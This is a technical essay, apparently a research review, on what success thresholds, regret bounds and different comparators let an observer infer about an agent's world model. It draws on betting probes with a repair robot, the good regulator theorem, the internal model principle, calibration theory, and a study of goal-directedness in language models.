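The right-hand side is below 1/2 whenever θ is above 1/2, so the robot must favour the better side on every covered bet. With θ = 0.9, it can back the worse side at most 10% of the time when the better side is certain to win, and at most 2.4% of the time at k = 36, where the better side wins 92% of the time. An observer who records which side the robot favours will see the preference change somewhere from k = 24 to k = 36. A deterministic robot gave the same range, so randomness does not widen it here.

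Cifuentes showed that a random agent with regret at most δ must favour the better side when b exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)). Setting this equal to θ gives the conversion for robots that may randomise:

δ = 1 − 1/(2θ).

A conditional threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a regret bound of about 0.44, and one of 2/3 to a regret bound of 0.25.

One half matters only because these bets have two sides. Suppose the observer instead offers ten bands, 0–10 breakages, 11–20, and so on up to 91–100, and the robot indicates its choice with its first few moves. A robot that picks a band at random wins a tenth of the time, whatever p is. If p is 0.3, the bands 21–30 and 31–40 win with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.44, and no other band reaches 0.02. A threshold of 0.4 therefore excludes the robot that picks at random, and any robot that passes must choose one of those two bands at least 74% of the time.

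### Bets on long shots

Cifuentes proves another theorem, using goals for which success thresholds are useless. An agent can meet each goal in only two ways, with r breakages in a row or with s trials in a row without a breakage. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment but had no strong guarantee for them.

An optimal robot offered a bet on either ten breakages in a row or 34 clean trials in a row chooses the breakages. Their probability is 0.3¹⁰, about 5.9 in a million, while that of the clean run is 0.7³⁴, about 5.4 in a million. If the observer shortens the clean run to 33 trials, its probability rises to 7.7 in a million and the robot bets on it instead. If p is the probability of a breakage, the observer learns from these two choices that p¹⁰ is at least (1 − p)³⁴ and at most (1 − p)³³, so p is between 0.299 and 0.303.

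A robot with a regret bound of 10% might choose wrongly at 34 trials, because 5.4 is more than 90% of 5.9. Only a bound below about 8.3% forces the right choice there. But the robot must still back the clean run at 33 trials and the breakages at 35, so its switch can move by only one trial, and the observer can still place p in a range about 0.007 wide. Each extra trial multiplies the clean run's probability by 0.7, so even allowing 50% regret can move the switch by only about two trials, however long the runs are. But for bets about counts, the range of possible switch points for a fixed regret widens as √n.

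The general procedure for a perfect agent has three steps.

1. The observer offers a bet on a single trial, and the robot's choice shows whether p is above or below one half. If it is above, breakages and non-breakages swap roles in the remaining steps.
2. The observer offers one breakage against n clean trials. If the robot backs the clean trials, p is at most about (log n)/n, and the observer estimates it as zero.
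3. Otherwise, the observer fixes the clean run at n trials and varies the number of breakages, r. The robot backs the breakages as long as r/n is at most log(1 − p)/log p, so the switch gives this ratio to within 1/n, and the observer solves for p.

When p is small, converting the ratio to p can multiply the error by a factor of order log n, so the final error is of order (log n)/n. Cifuentes proves the same rate for a deterministic agent with any fixed regret bound below 1/2. The proof uses runs of up to 3n trials, which gives a goal depth of 6n + 1. Cifuentes says that the limit of 1/2 is needed only to keep the proof simple and that the technique probably works for any δ.

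For a fixed regret above zero, Cifuentes's error bound shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n that Richens and colleagues guarantee. For a perfect agent, bets on counts give a tighter bound of 1/n. With n = 100, that is 0.01, compared with 0.092 for Cifuentes's bound. His goals are much simpler, though, because each lists two sequences of events, whereas a bet on a count lists all 2ⁿ.

However, the premise is much harder to satisfy. A robot must rank two events correctly even though it will almost never see either, and confirming that its regret is low would take millions of attempts per bet.

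No practical threshold can replace the regret bound here. The better side of the bet with 34 clean trials wins fewer than six times in a million, so every robot fails any threshold that a tester would normally set, and a conditional threshold never applies. A robot could meet a threshold of 5.5 in a million on this bet only by choosing the better side, but every robot would fail that threshold on the bet between 20 breakages and 68 clean trials, where the better side wins about three times in 10¹¹. The tester would need a new threshold for each bet, and would have to work out which side was better before setting it.

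An agent can meet ordinary success thresholds on short runs, but its passing gives little information. Suppose a robot must bet on either a breakage in one trial or s clean trials in a row, and the success threshold θ is 0.25. A robot that always bets on the breakage wins 30% of the time, so it passes for every s, and the observer learns only that the breakage probability p is at least 0.25. A regret bound of 10% would require the robot to bet on the clean run at s = 3, where that run has a probability of 0.34.

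Other probes have the same limitation. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent choose between betting on exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. On the repair machine, these bets can't be used with a threshold above 0.087, because no exact number of breakages in 100 trials is more likely than that.

### Streaks, where a threshold gives a number

A threshold can also be the more informative criterion. Suppose the machine is working and the goal is to keep it working at each of the next ten steps. At each step, routine repair keeps it working with probability 0.8, and calling does so with probability 0.7. A robot that always repairs therefore succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.

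An observer who sees the agent repair every time, and knows that it meets a threshold of 0.1, can conclude that the repair's success rate, raised to the tenth power, is at least 0.1. The rate is therefore at least 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.794, which is very close to the true value. The observer learns nothing about calling.

If the observer knows instead that the robot's regret is at most 10%, they can conclude that calling keeps the machine working at most about 1% more often per step than repairing does. This limits the difference tightly, but both rates could be close to zero. An observer who knows both facts has a minimum for how often repairing keeps the machine working and a limit on how much better calling could be.

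Even a low threshold implies a high repair rate if the streak is long enough. Passing a threshold of θ over m steps implies a per-step rate of at least θ^(1/m), which approaches 1 as m grows. This is only a lower limit, and to find an upper limit the observer needs a goal that becomes easier as the repair rate falls, such as the opposite side of an either-or bet.

### Goals that no one fails

Some goals are uninformative under either criterion, such as getting the broken machine to work eventually. Another is "eventually reach s" in any finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other. A policy that acts entirely at random has some chance of reaching s from every state, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. It therefore passes every threshold, including θ = 1, and has zero regret in both the ratio and the additive sense.

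The policy can be extremely bad by ordinary standards. For example, a lock might have 20 positions and five buttons, where at each position one button moves the lock forward and the other four send it back to the start. An agent that knows the combination opens the lock in 19 presses. An agent that presses buttons at random needs about 24 trillion presses on average, which would take about 750,000 years at one press per second. Both succeed with probability 1, so neither criterion distinguishes them.

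Adding more sub-goals of the same kind doesn't make a goal more informative. The goal "eventually open the lock, then eventually return to the start, then eventually open it again" has a depth of 3, and the random agent achieves it with probability 1, as it would at a depth of 3,000. The deep goals in the probes are informative because they include outcomes that must occur at the next step, so the agent can't retry.

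A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent must open the lock in 19 presses, the random agent succeeds about once in 19 trillion attempts, while the best policy still succeeds every time. Since V* is 1, a threshold of θ and a regret bound of 1 − θ are now the same test. Only one sequence of presses works, so the agent's chance of success is the product of its chances of pressing the right button at each position. If this product is above one half, every factor must be above one half. With one goal and a threshold just above one half, the observer can therefore read the whole combination from the button the agent favours at each position.

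The table compares the two criteria for each type of goal. Here p is the probability of a single transition, and n is the number of trials.

| Goal | What a success threshold θ reveals | What a ratio regret bound δ reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Either-or bet on a count, agent never randomises | p, with an error of order 1/√n; above θ = 1/2 only as a conditional threshold, which reveals less as θ rises | p, with an error of order 1/√n, for any δ below 1 |
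| Either-or bet on a count, agent may randomise | Nothing for certain if θ is 1/2 or less; p if θ is a conditional threshold above 1/2 | p, for any δ below 1/2 |
| Either-or bet on two long runs | Nothing at any practical θ | p, with an error of order (log n)/n, if the agent never randomises and δ is below 1/2 |
| Unbroken streak | A minimum success rate for the action the agent uses | A limit on how much better the alternatives could be |
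| Open the lock before the deadline | The combination, if θ is above 1/2 | The combination, if δ is below 1/2 |
| Eventually reach a state | Nothing | Nothing |

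## What do the older theorems on regulators infer from success or optimality?

A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity where it should be, as a thermostat does with room temperature. By the 1970s, researchers in cybernetics and control theory were arguing that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Their two best-known results start from different premises. The good regulator theorem assumes that no other regulator could do better, so it requires zero regret. The internal model principle assumes that the regulator succeeds, whether or not another could do better.

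### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) first define success as reaching one of a set of good outcomes. For a hunter shooting at a pheasant, these are the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird, and a good regulator achieves one of them whatever the wind or the light. Their proof instead uses the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. Under this criterion, a regulator is successful if no other regulator would make the outcome more predictable.

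In Conant and Ashby's theorem, the regulator sees the system's state and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. If a regulator sometimes brought about outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it would not be optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its response is a function of the system's state. They concede that other optimal regulators may not be models, and describe those as "unnecessarily complex".

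But a function can be constant. Suppose a machine has an electrical fault on half of all mornings and a mechanical fault on the other half. The right repair gets it working, the wrong one leaves it broken, and switching off the power leaves it idle. A robot that always makes the right repair gets a working machine every day, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. A robot that switches off the power every morning also gets zero entropy, because the machine is idle every day and entropy doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good. By the theorem's definitions, both robots are good regulators and both are models of the machine, although the second never has to look at it.

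Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a similar example. On a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in, the simplest good regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, and that angle counts as a model of where the hole is. Despite these objections, the claim in the theorem's title is still accepted. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, fully grants that regulation requires an internal model and cites the theorem for it.

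### Many possible games

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected that a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output would also count as a model, and that Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the state perfectly and so has nothing to infer. In his repaired version, the regulator sees some data and stores something in memory. It later receives a second input that determines which game it is playing, meaning which actions pay off in which states, and it must then act using only its memory and that input.

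Suppose the robot inspects a machine in the evening and must act in the morning without another look. Either the motor or the pump is at fault. The probability that it is the motor is 0.8 if the robot smelled burning and 0.7 if it heard a hum. If the robot's only task is to replace the faulty part, it should replace the motor in both cases, so it needs no memory of the inspection. Now suppose the right replacement earns 1, and a manager may offer a fixed payment for calling an engineer instead. If the offer is 0.75, the robot should replace the motor after a burning smell and call an engineer after a hum, so its memory must distinguish the two. If the manager might make any offer between 0 and 1, the memory must distinguish any two observations that imply different probabilities of a motor fault.

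In general, Wentworth assumes that for any two different sets of beliefs about the system's state, some game has a different best strategy under each. He also assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and stores as little information as it can. Its memory then corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's states given the first round of data. If the robot didn't have to minimize what it stores, it could record the evening's sounds and work everything out in the morning.

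Variety matters because each extra game sets a different dividing line between actions, as the lottery tickets do in Nayebi's bets and the number k does in Richens and colleagues' probe. But Wentworth's conclusion concerns beliefs about the system's present state, and his set-up assumes a separate memory through which the information must pass.

His proof requires exact optimality, but in the example a robot allowed a small amount of regret could have a less precise memory. If its memory treats 0.70 and 0.71 as the same, it chooses wrongly only when the offer lies between them, and then loses at most 0.01. If its additive regret had to stay below 0.05 for every offer, its memory would still have to separate 0.7 from 0.8.

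### The internal model principle

Control theorists usually trace the internal model principle to Francis and Wonham (1976), *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. To illustrate it, suppose a room loses heat at a steady 2 kW and a heater should hold it at 20 °C. The simplest controller supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall, say 1 kW for each degree. The room then settles at 18 °C, because it takes a shortfall of two degrees to produce 2 kW. At 10 kW for each degree, it settles at 19.8 °C. No proportional setting can hold the room at exactly 20 °C, because the heater would be off at that temperature.

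With a memory, the controller can store a number m that rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, and add m kW to the heater's output. The temperature can settle only when m stops changing, which happens only at 20 °C, and m is then 2. If the insulation deteriorates and the heat loss rises to 3 kW, the room cools for a while, m climbs to 3, and the temperature returns to 20 °C. In this simple case, the model is the rule that m follows when the error is zero, which is to stay constant, as the heat loss does.

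Suppose instead that the heat loss swings between 1 and 3 kW every 24 hours. The memory m no longer suffices, because it stays constant when the error is zero, but the heater's output has to rise and fall. The controller needs a component that produces a 24-hour wave without any input. Two numbers can do this if each sets how fast the other changes, like the position and speed of a pendulum. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a textbook chapter, describes sinusoidal signals with equations of this kind, which fix the frequency and leave the amplitude and phase free. The controller must have the right frequency built in, but it can get the amplitude and phase from its early errors.

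The general argument has four steps.

1. The controller receives only the error. Once the error stays at zero, nothing more reaches the controller from outside.
2. The heater must still cancel a heat loss that keeps changing.
3. The controller's own state must therefore generate the right output, by a rule that uses no input.
4. Heat losses that differ in size or timing require different outputs, so they must correspond to different states of the controller.

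The controller thus contains a process that runs in step with the disturbance. This conclusion doesn't require comparing the controller with the best possible one. Zero error can't be improved on, so it also means zero regret.

Perfect regulation doesn't by itself imply an internal model, though. Suppose the proportional controller has an outdoor sensor that measures the heat loss at every moment, and the heater adds exactly that much heat. The room stays at 20 °C through the daily cycle, but the controller contains no 24-hour wave because it copies the wave from the sensor. Step 1 of the argument above excludes this controller by assuming that the controller receives only the error. In a later note also titled *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) replaces this assumption with robustness, meaning that regulation must stay perfect when the system's parameters change.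 If the heater ages and delivers only 90% of the heat it should, the controller with the outdoor sensor settles about 0.2 °C too low when the heat loss is 2 kW. Wonham concludes that perfect regulation that survives a rich enough set of such changes requires both error feedback and an internal model.

The remaining assumptions are that the controlled system, whatever its initial state, settles into a pattern determined by the disturbance, and that different disturbances eventually produce different states in the controller. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, an earlier paper, proved the result for linear systems and small changes of specified types. Wonham's 2018 version applies to any finite set of states.

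### How little can count as a model

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined a similar abstract version of the principle. They found it hard to motivate the assumption that each state of the disturbance goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, the controller still has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the room and the controller itself. A model here is a simplified copy, in which each system state corresponds to one controller state, possibly shared with other system states, and the two change in step.

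An observer can read this correspondence backwards. Given the controller's state, the observer treats the set of states the system could be in as the controller's belief. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with a very limited form of Bayesian updating, in which beliefs contain no probabilities, never overlap, and change in the same way whatever the controller observes.

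Thobani argues that the abstract principle applies even to a rock. Waves on a beach alternate between high and low. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves, or drags it to the seabed, and the rock's radioactive emissions serve as a clock. An observer who knows the rock's position and the time on this clock can work out the height of the current wave. The rock's states, grouped suitably, change in step with the waves and so meet the principle's definition of a model, but the rock does nothing with this information. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, makes a related point with two accurate clocks in different towns. Each models the other by this definition, yet moving the hands of one has no effect on the other.

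These examples are possible because the abstract version never requires the controller to affect anything. The heater's 24-hour wave is different because it produces the heat that keeps the room at 20 °C. But the principle still guarantees a model only for states where regulation is already perfect. The wave contains no information about how to warm the room from 10 °C.

How much this leaves out depends on the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden coin that an agent can either toss again or leave alone, getting an unreliable reading each time. An agent that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row needs only a finite model to predict its own interactions with it. But a model that covers every possible sequence of actions has infinitely many states, because each further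 reading of an untouched coin can shift the probabilities again.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every successful regulator, using a weaker definition of a model. An observer chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there are some starting states from which the two never leave the good set. This success criterion has no comparator, and the observer can apply it both to a thermostat and to an organism that regulates its own body temperature.

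Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above, and makes no change at 20 °C. Starting from 19 °C with the heater on, the temperature cycles through 20, 21, 20 and 19 °C, so it always stays in the good range of 19 to 21 °C. At the start of each step, the room is at 19 or 20 °C if the heater is on and at 20 or 21 °C if it is off.

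The observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs also update sensibly. If the heater is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21 °C. If the reading is then 20 °C, the thermostat stays on, which again stands for "19 or 20". This belief is less precise than the reading allows, but it is still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

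They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe beliefs to it in this way, with every belief implying that the goal is currently met. The proof is short because the beliefs are the safe combinations that showed the agent to be successful, sorted by the agent's state. The observer thus learns nothing about the agent's mechanism beyond what was used to establish its success. A different goal or different safe combinations would give different beliefs.

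Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in one of the safe positions never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence, and describing the detective as having beliefs is informative. Their theorem does not measure where an agent lies between the two.

### When success is only approximate

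The internal model principle no longer implies that the controller contains a model if the room may stray slightly from 20 °C. If the heat loss still swings between 1 and 3 kW, a controller without memory that supplies 15 kW for each degree of shortfall will keep the shortfall to at most 0.2 °C once the room has settled. This controller passes any test that allows an error of 0.2 °C, yet it contains nothing with a 24-hour period. Allowing only 0.02 °C would still not require a model, because a response ten times as strong would pass. Wonham notes that feedback alone can reduce the error only through strong responses, so a tester could exclude such controllers by also limiting the strength of the response.

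Baltieri and colleagues point out that a controller that must stay within a margin of error despite noise has to keep reacting to the noise, even while it is succeeding. Information then keeps arriving from outside, so Step 1 of the argument fails. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues assumes a deterministic world and an agent that never leaves the good set, and they say its extension to random systems isn't obvious.

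*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) does draw a conclusion from partial success, but it relies on a comparison with the unregulated system and an assumption about prior probabilities. Ruffini records the system's output with the regulator on and with it off, and defines Δ as the number of bits by which turning the regulator on shortens the shortest computer program that prints the record. He assumes that worlds and regulators with shorter descriptions are more likely beforehand. The probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is then at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits that the two descriptions share. If Δ is 20, a pair that shares no information has a probability of at most about a millionth of that constant. Ruffini counts any shared information as a model, so the regulator need not contain a copy of the world's dynamics.

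| Result | What the regulator must achieve | Compared with | What counts as a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The lowest possible entropy, without needless variation | Every other regulator | Any fixed response to each state, even a constant one |
| Wentworth's repair | The best result in every game, with the smallest possible memory | Every other regulator | A memory that matches the probabilities of the system's states |
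| Internal model principle | An error that goes to zero and stays there, with error feedback or under changing parameters | Nothing | A process that runs in step with the disturbance |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in the good set for ever, from some starting states | Nothing | Beliefs that an observer can consistently ascribe |
| Ruffini | An output that is simpler than without the regulator | No regulation | Any information shared with the world |

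Exact success can therefore force a controller to have a particular structure without any comparator, provided that the success persists when the system changes or that the controller sees only its own error. Approximate success forces such structure only under some further condition. The bets on machine breakages met such a condition, because a deterministic robot had to choose between two opposite outcomes. The heater example involves no such choice, so a controller can keep the temperature within 0.2 °C of its target without any information about the daily cycle.

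## How does the choice of comparator change the inference?

The robot from the earlier example estimates the machine's breakage rate at 20% when it is really 30%. On the probe's 101 bets, it therefore starts backing "at most k" breakages in 100 trials at k = 20 instead of k = 30. Averaged over the bets, it still wins 90% of the time. The table compares this result with four comparators.

| Comparator | Comparator's average win rate | Robot's regret |
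|---|---|---|
| The best possible policy | 96% | 7% |
| The best policy that backs the same side on every bet | 70% | none (20 points ahead) |
| The best policy according to the robot's own estimate | 97%, if the estimate were right | none |
| A coin toss | 50% | none (40 points ahead) |

The robot has no regret against three of the four, and only the best possible policy exposes its mistake.

### Policies that must treat every goal alike

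The 70% in the second row comes from a class of two policies, "always back at most k" and "always back more than k". If X is the number of breakages, the probabilities P(X > k) for k from 0 to 100 add up to the average of X, which is 30. Always backing "more than k" therefore wins 30/101 of the time, or 0.30, and always backing "at most k" wins 71/101, or 0.70. An unrestricted optimal policy averages 0.96 because it has a substantial chance of losing only when k is close to 30.

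Suppose the observer knows that a robot belongs to this class and has no regret against the class. If the robot always backs "at most k", then 101 − 100p is at least 100p, so p is at most 0.505. The observer learns only whether p is below about one half. The robot would behave the same way whether the machine breaks 1% or 49% of the time.

An observer can learn a little more from a robot outside the class. A robot that switches at k = 30 wins about 101 − |30 − 100p| bets in total, unless 30 is very close to 100p. It matches both members of the class only if p is between 0.15 and about 0.65. If the observer had known that the robot had no regret against the best possible policy, they could have inferred p to within 0.01 from the same switch.

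Richer comparator classes give sharper estimates of p. Suppose the comparator may choose a side separately for each block of ten bets (k = 0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on). If a robot in this class has no regret and changes sides between the blocks 20–29 and 30–39, then p is between about 0.25 and 0.35.

All of this depends on the tester choosing one member of the class for the whole list of bets. If the tester may choose a different member for each bet, even the two-member class is as demanding as the best possible policy, because one of its two members always picks the right side.

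### A simple agent in a complicated world

In a complicated environment, even evaluating the best possible policy may take an impractically long time, so designers have reason to prefer a restricted comparator. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent that uses a fixed rule to compress everything it has seen into a short summary. For each combination of summary and action, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward. It takes the action with the highest estimate and inflates the estimates of combinations it has rarely tried, so that it tries them again. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard method called "model-free" because the agent never estimates how the environment works.

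The comparators are the policies that choose actions from the same summary of history as the agent. The summary loses information when two histories share it but an action is worth more after one than after the other. Dong and colleagues call the largest such difference in value the distortion. They prove that the agent's average reward per step eventually falls short of the best that any policy could achieve by at most four times the distortion, provided that the best comparator's average reward settles in finite time. In some environments, every comparator falls short by at least the distortion. The time the agent needs depends on the number of summaries and actions and on how long the best comparator's average reward takes to settle, but not on how complex the environment is.

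In one example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival and fast service costs $0.50 per step. Customers stay away if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, so the agent has four values to estimate. It learned to earn more over time. Two simpler agents stuck to slow service, even though one of them experimented with a little more fast service. That agent learned almost nothing from the experiment, because one long wait among the last dozen customers is enough to keep others away.

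The Q-learning agent's table contains no record of the last dozen customers and no rule about reputation. Its low regret shows that such a crude summary is enough to earn money at this station, which reflects the task as much as the agent. The station has a single reward, and a policy for a single reward contains little information about its environment in any case.

### The best fixed action and the best substitution

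If the summary has only one possible value, the comparators shrink to policies that act the same way at every step. Learning theorists have studied this case for decades. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, distinguish three kinds of regret over a sequence of rounds:

- External regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best single action, chosen with hindsight.
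- Internal regret is the most the agent could have saved by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. Their example is "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".
- Swap regret allows a replacement for every action at once.

Suppose the robot can also reset the machine. Over 100 days, it calls an engineer on 50 and repairs the machine itself on the other 50. The table shows how many days each action worked or would have worked.

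| Action | Days the robot called | Days the robot repaired | All 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Repair | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Reset | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| What the robot did | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The robot beat every fixed action, so its external regret is zero. But if it had reset the machine each time it chose to call, it would have succeeded on 70 days, so its swap regret is 10.

An agent can keep external regret low by tracking how well each action has done and shifting its choices towards the better ones. With N actions and T rounds, the regret of good algorithms grows no faster than √(T log N), so the average regret per round goes to zero. This holds for every sequence of losses, even one an adversary chooses. Since the guarantee needs no regularity in the environment, low external regret can't be evidence that an agent has found any.

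Low swap regret is harder to achieve than low external regret. Blum and Mansour build an agent with low swap regret from N copies of an agent with low external regret, one for each action. Copy i learns what would have been best on the rounds when the combined agent takes action i. The combined agent's regret grows as √(TN log N), so it needs about N times as many rounds as a single copy to reach the same average regret.

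If the robot had no swap regret, an observer can infer something from each of its choices. On the days it called, for example, calling worked at least as often as repairing or resetting would have. External regret only supports a comparison with always taking the same action over the whole period. Even without swap regret, though, the robot did well only on average, and it may have treated days alike that needed different actions.

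Low swap regret also allows an inference about groups. Blum and Mansour describe commuters who each choose a route every morning and learn only how long that route took. If every driver's average swap regret goes to zero, the pattern of traffic approaches a correlated equilibrium, even if no driver models the others. In a correlated equilibrium, no driver who knows only their own recommended route would gain by taking a different one.

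### Forecasts that match the frequencies

Forecasters face a version of the same test. A forecaster is calibrated if the machine breaks on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of a breakage, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose a forecaster said 40% on 100 days and the machine broke on 30 of them. The average squared error is 0.22, but it would have been 0.21 if the forecaster had said 30%. The difference, (0.4 − 0.3)², is what those days add to the usual measure of miscalibration. A forecaster is therefore calibrated exactly when they have no swap regret, where actions are forecasts, losses are squared errors, and each forecast value may be replaced by another fixed number.

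Miscalibration also harms people who act on the forecasts. If a standby engineer costs 0.35 a day and an unattended breakage costs 1, a 40% forecast of breakage makes the engineer worth paying for. But if the true frequency is 30%, going without costs only 0.30 a day on average, so following the forecast wastes 0.05 a day. If the engineer cost 0.50, the same forecast would do no harm, because going without is cheaper at either probability. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that if people always take the best action according to the forecast, their regret equals the forecaster's calibration score, computed with a penalty that depends on their payoffs. It also proves that a calibrated forecaster leaves everyone with vanishing regret simultaneously, whatever their payoffs, as long as these are bounded.

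A calibrated forecaster can still know very little. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use an alternating sequence of outcomes. Their three forecasters compare as follows when applied to a machine that breaks every second day.

| Forecasts on successive days | Swap regret | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 0 |

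The forecaster in the middle row has more swap regret than the one in the top row, which has none, even though only the middle-row forecaster has noticed the pattern. Measured against a forecaster who makes no errors, their order reverses, with a regret of 0.25 for the top row and 0.01 for the middle row.

Foster and Vohra go further and show that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can become calibrated on any sequence, a result they first published in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce its strategy, including any coin tosses it planned to use, the forecaster could work out the chance of each next outcome, round it, use it as the forecast, and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem for games of pure conflict, some randomised strategy does as well without the announcement. The forecaster must randomise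 because Nature can defeat anyone whose next forecast it can predict.

Requiring calibration on many subsets of days, such as every second day or every day after a breakage, does not solve the problem. A forecaster can be calibrated under every rule that a computer program could use to pick out days and still know nothing in this sense.

How much an observer can learn from calibration therefore depends on the environment. Every breakage trial has the same probability of 0.3, so sorting the trials by past results cannot produce a group with a different long-run frequency. A calibrated forecaster must end up saying "30%" almost always, and an observer can learn the probability from the forecasts. When the machine alternates, calibration guarantees only that the forecast is right on average over the days the forecaster treats as alike.

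### Letting the comparator see more

The comparators for calibration can only replace one number with another. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) uses comparators that can draw on information about each case. In ordinary agnostic learning, a predictor must do nearly as well as the best single rule in some class. In the swap version, an adversary groups the cases by the prediction they received and picks the best rule in the class for each group. The predictor must do nearly as well as these rules combined. As with the two-member class of bets, the comparator becomes stronger when the tester may choose a different member for each group.

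Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 machines a 30% chance of breaking, and 25 of the 50 old machines and 5 of the 50 new ones break. The predictor is calibrated, since 30 machines break in total. But if the class contains the rule "50% if old, 10% if new", the adversary can use it to reduce the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. The predictor's swap regret is 0.04, and it can reduce this only by giving old and new machines different predictions.

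Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups. Gopalan and colleagues prove that three properties are equivalent for any class of rules: a swap form of multicalibration for that class, no swap regret against it in squared error, and no swap regret against it for every well-behaved convex loss function, even if an adversary chooses both the rule and the loss separately for each predicted value. A predictor with no swap regret in squared error therefore has none for the other losses either. The non-swap requirement for many losses is provably weaker.

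Good performance and the property imply each other. An observer who knows the class knows exactly which distinctions the predictions must reflect, and age is one of them only if some rule in the class uses it. However, the property constrains only the predictions, not the mechanism that makes them.

### The agent's own beliefs

So far every comparator has been judged by what really happens. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, M. The regret bound keeps its form, but both success probabilities come from M:

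V_M(π, goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest V_M that any policy can reach.

The recovery theorem then holds unchanged, except that the observer recovers M. For the robot that believes the breakage rate is 20%, the observer's estimate is 0.20. At k = 25 the robot bets on "at most 25", which it thinks is very likely. That bet wins 16% of the time and the opposite bet wins 84%, so the robot's true regret is 81%, although its regret is zero under its own beliefs.

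A smaller δ here means that the agent plans better with its beliefs, whether or not they are true. The criterion can still rule out inconsistency. No breakage rate makes it reasonable to bet on "at most 10" in one bet and "more than 50" in another, so a robot that does both fails for any small δ, whatever M is.

Richens and colleagues note that this version assumes the agent has a world model, so it can't prove that the agent has one. They find it appealing as a representation theorem, a way to ascribe beliefs to an agent from its behaviour. It requires less than Savage's theorem because a policy shows only the agent's favourite option, whereas Savage's theorem requires a consistent ranking of all of them.

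If an agent has low regret both by its own model and in reality, its switch point must be close to both the value it believes and the true value. Those two values must then be close to each other, which neither bound implies alone.

### The agent's own abilities

When an agent falls short of the best possible policy, it may have been unable to do better or may not have used the abilities it had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this score:

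(agent's average result − random policy's) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random policy's).

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the agent's abilities.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. With five blocks, the best pair averages 17.5 cm and a random pair 15 cm. Suppose two agents both build towers of 16 cm, but the first measures well enough to reach 17 cm, while the second can reach only 16 cm. Both have a regret of 9% against the best possible policy. The first scores 0.5 because it achieves half the gain over a random pair that its skill would allow, and the second scores 1 because it achieves all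 of it.

To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors, added errors of that size to the true heights in a simulation, and noted which pair looked tallest. They tested eight language models available in early 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then chose worse blocks than they could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to the level it could have achieved.

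No model performed perfectly on a task that included carrying out a plan, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had goal-directedness scores close to 1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they could execute plans almost without error when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the larger task. Across models, regret and goal-directedness were only weakly related.

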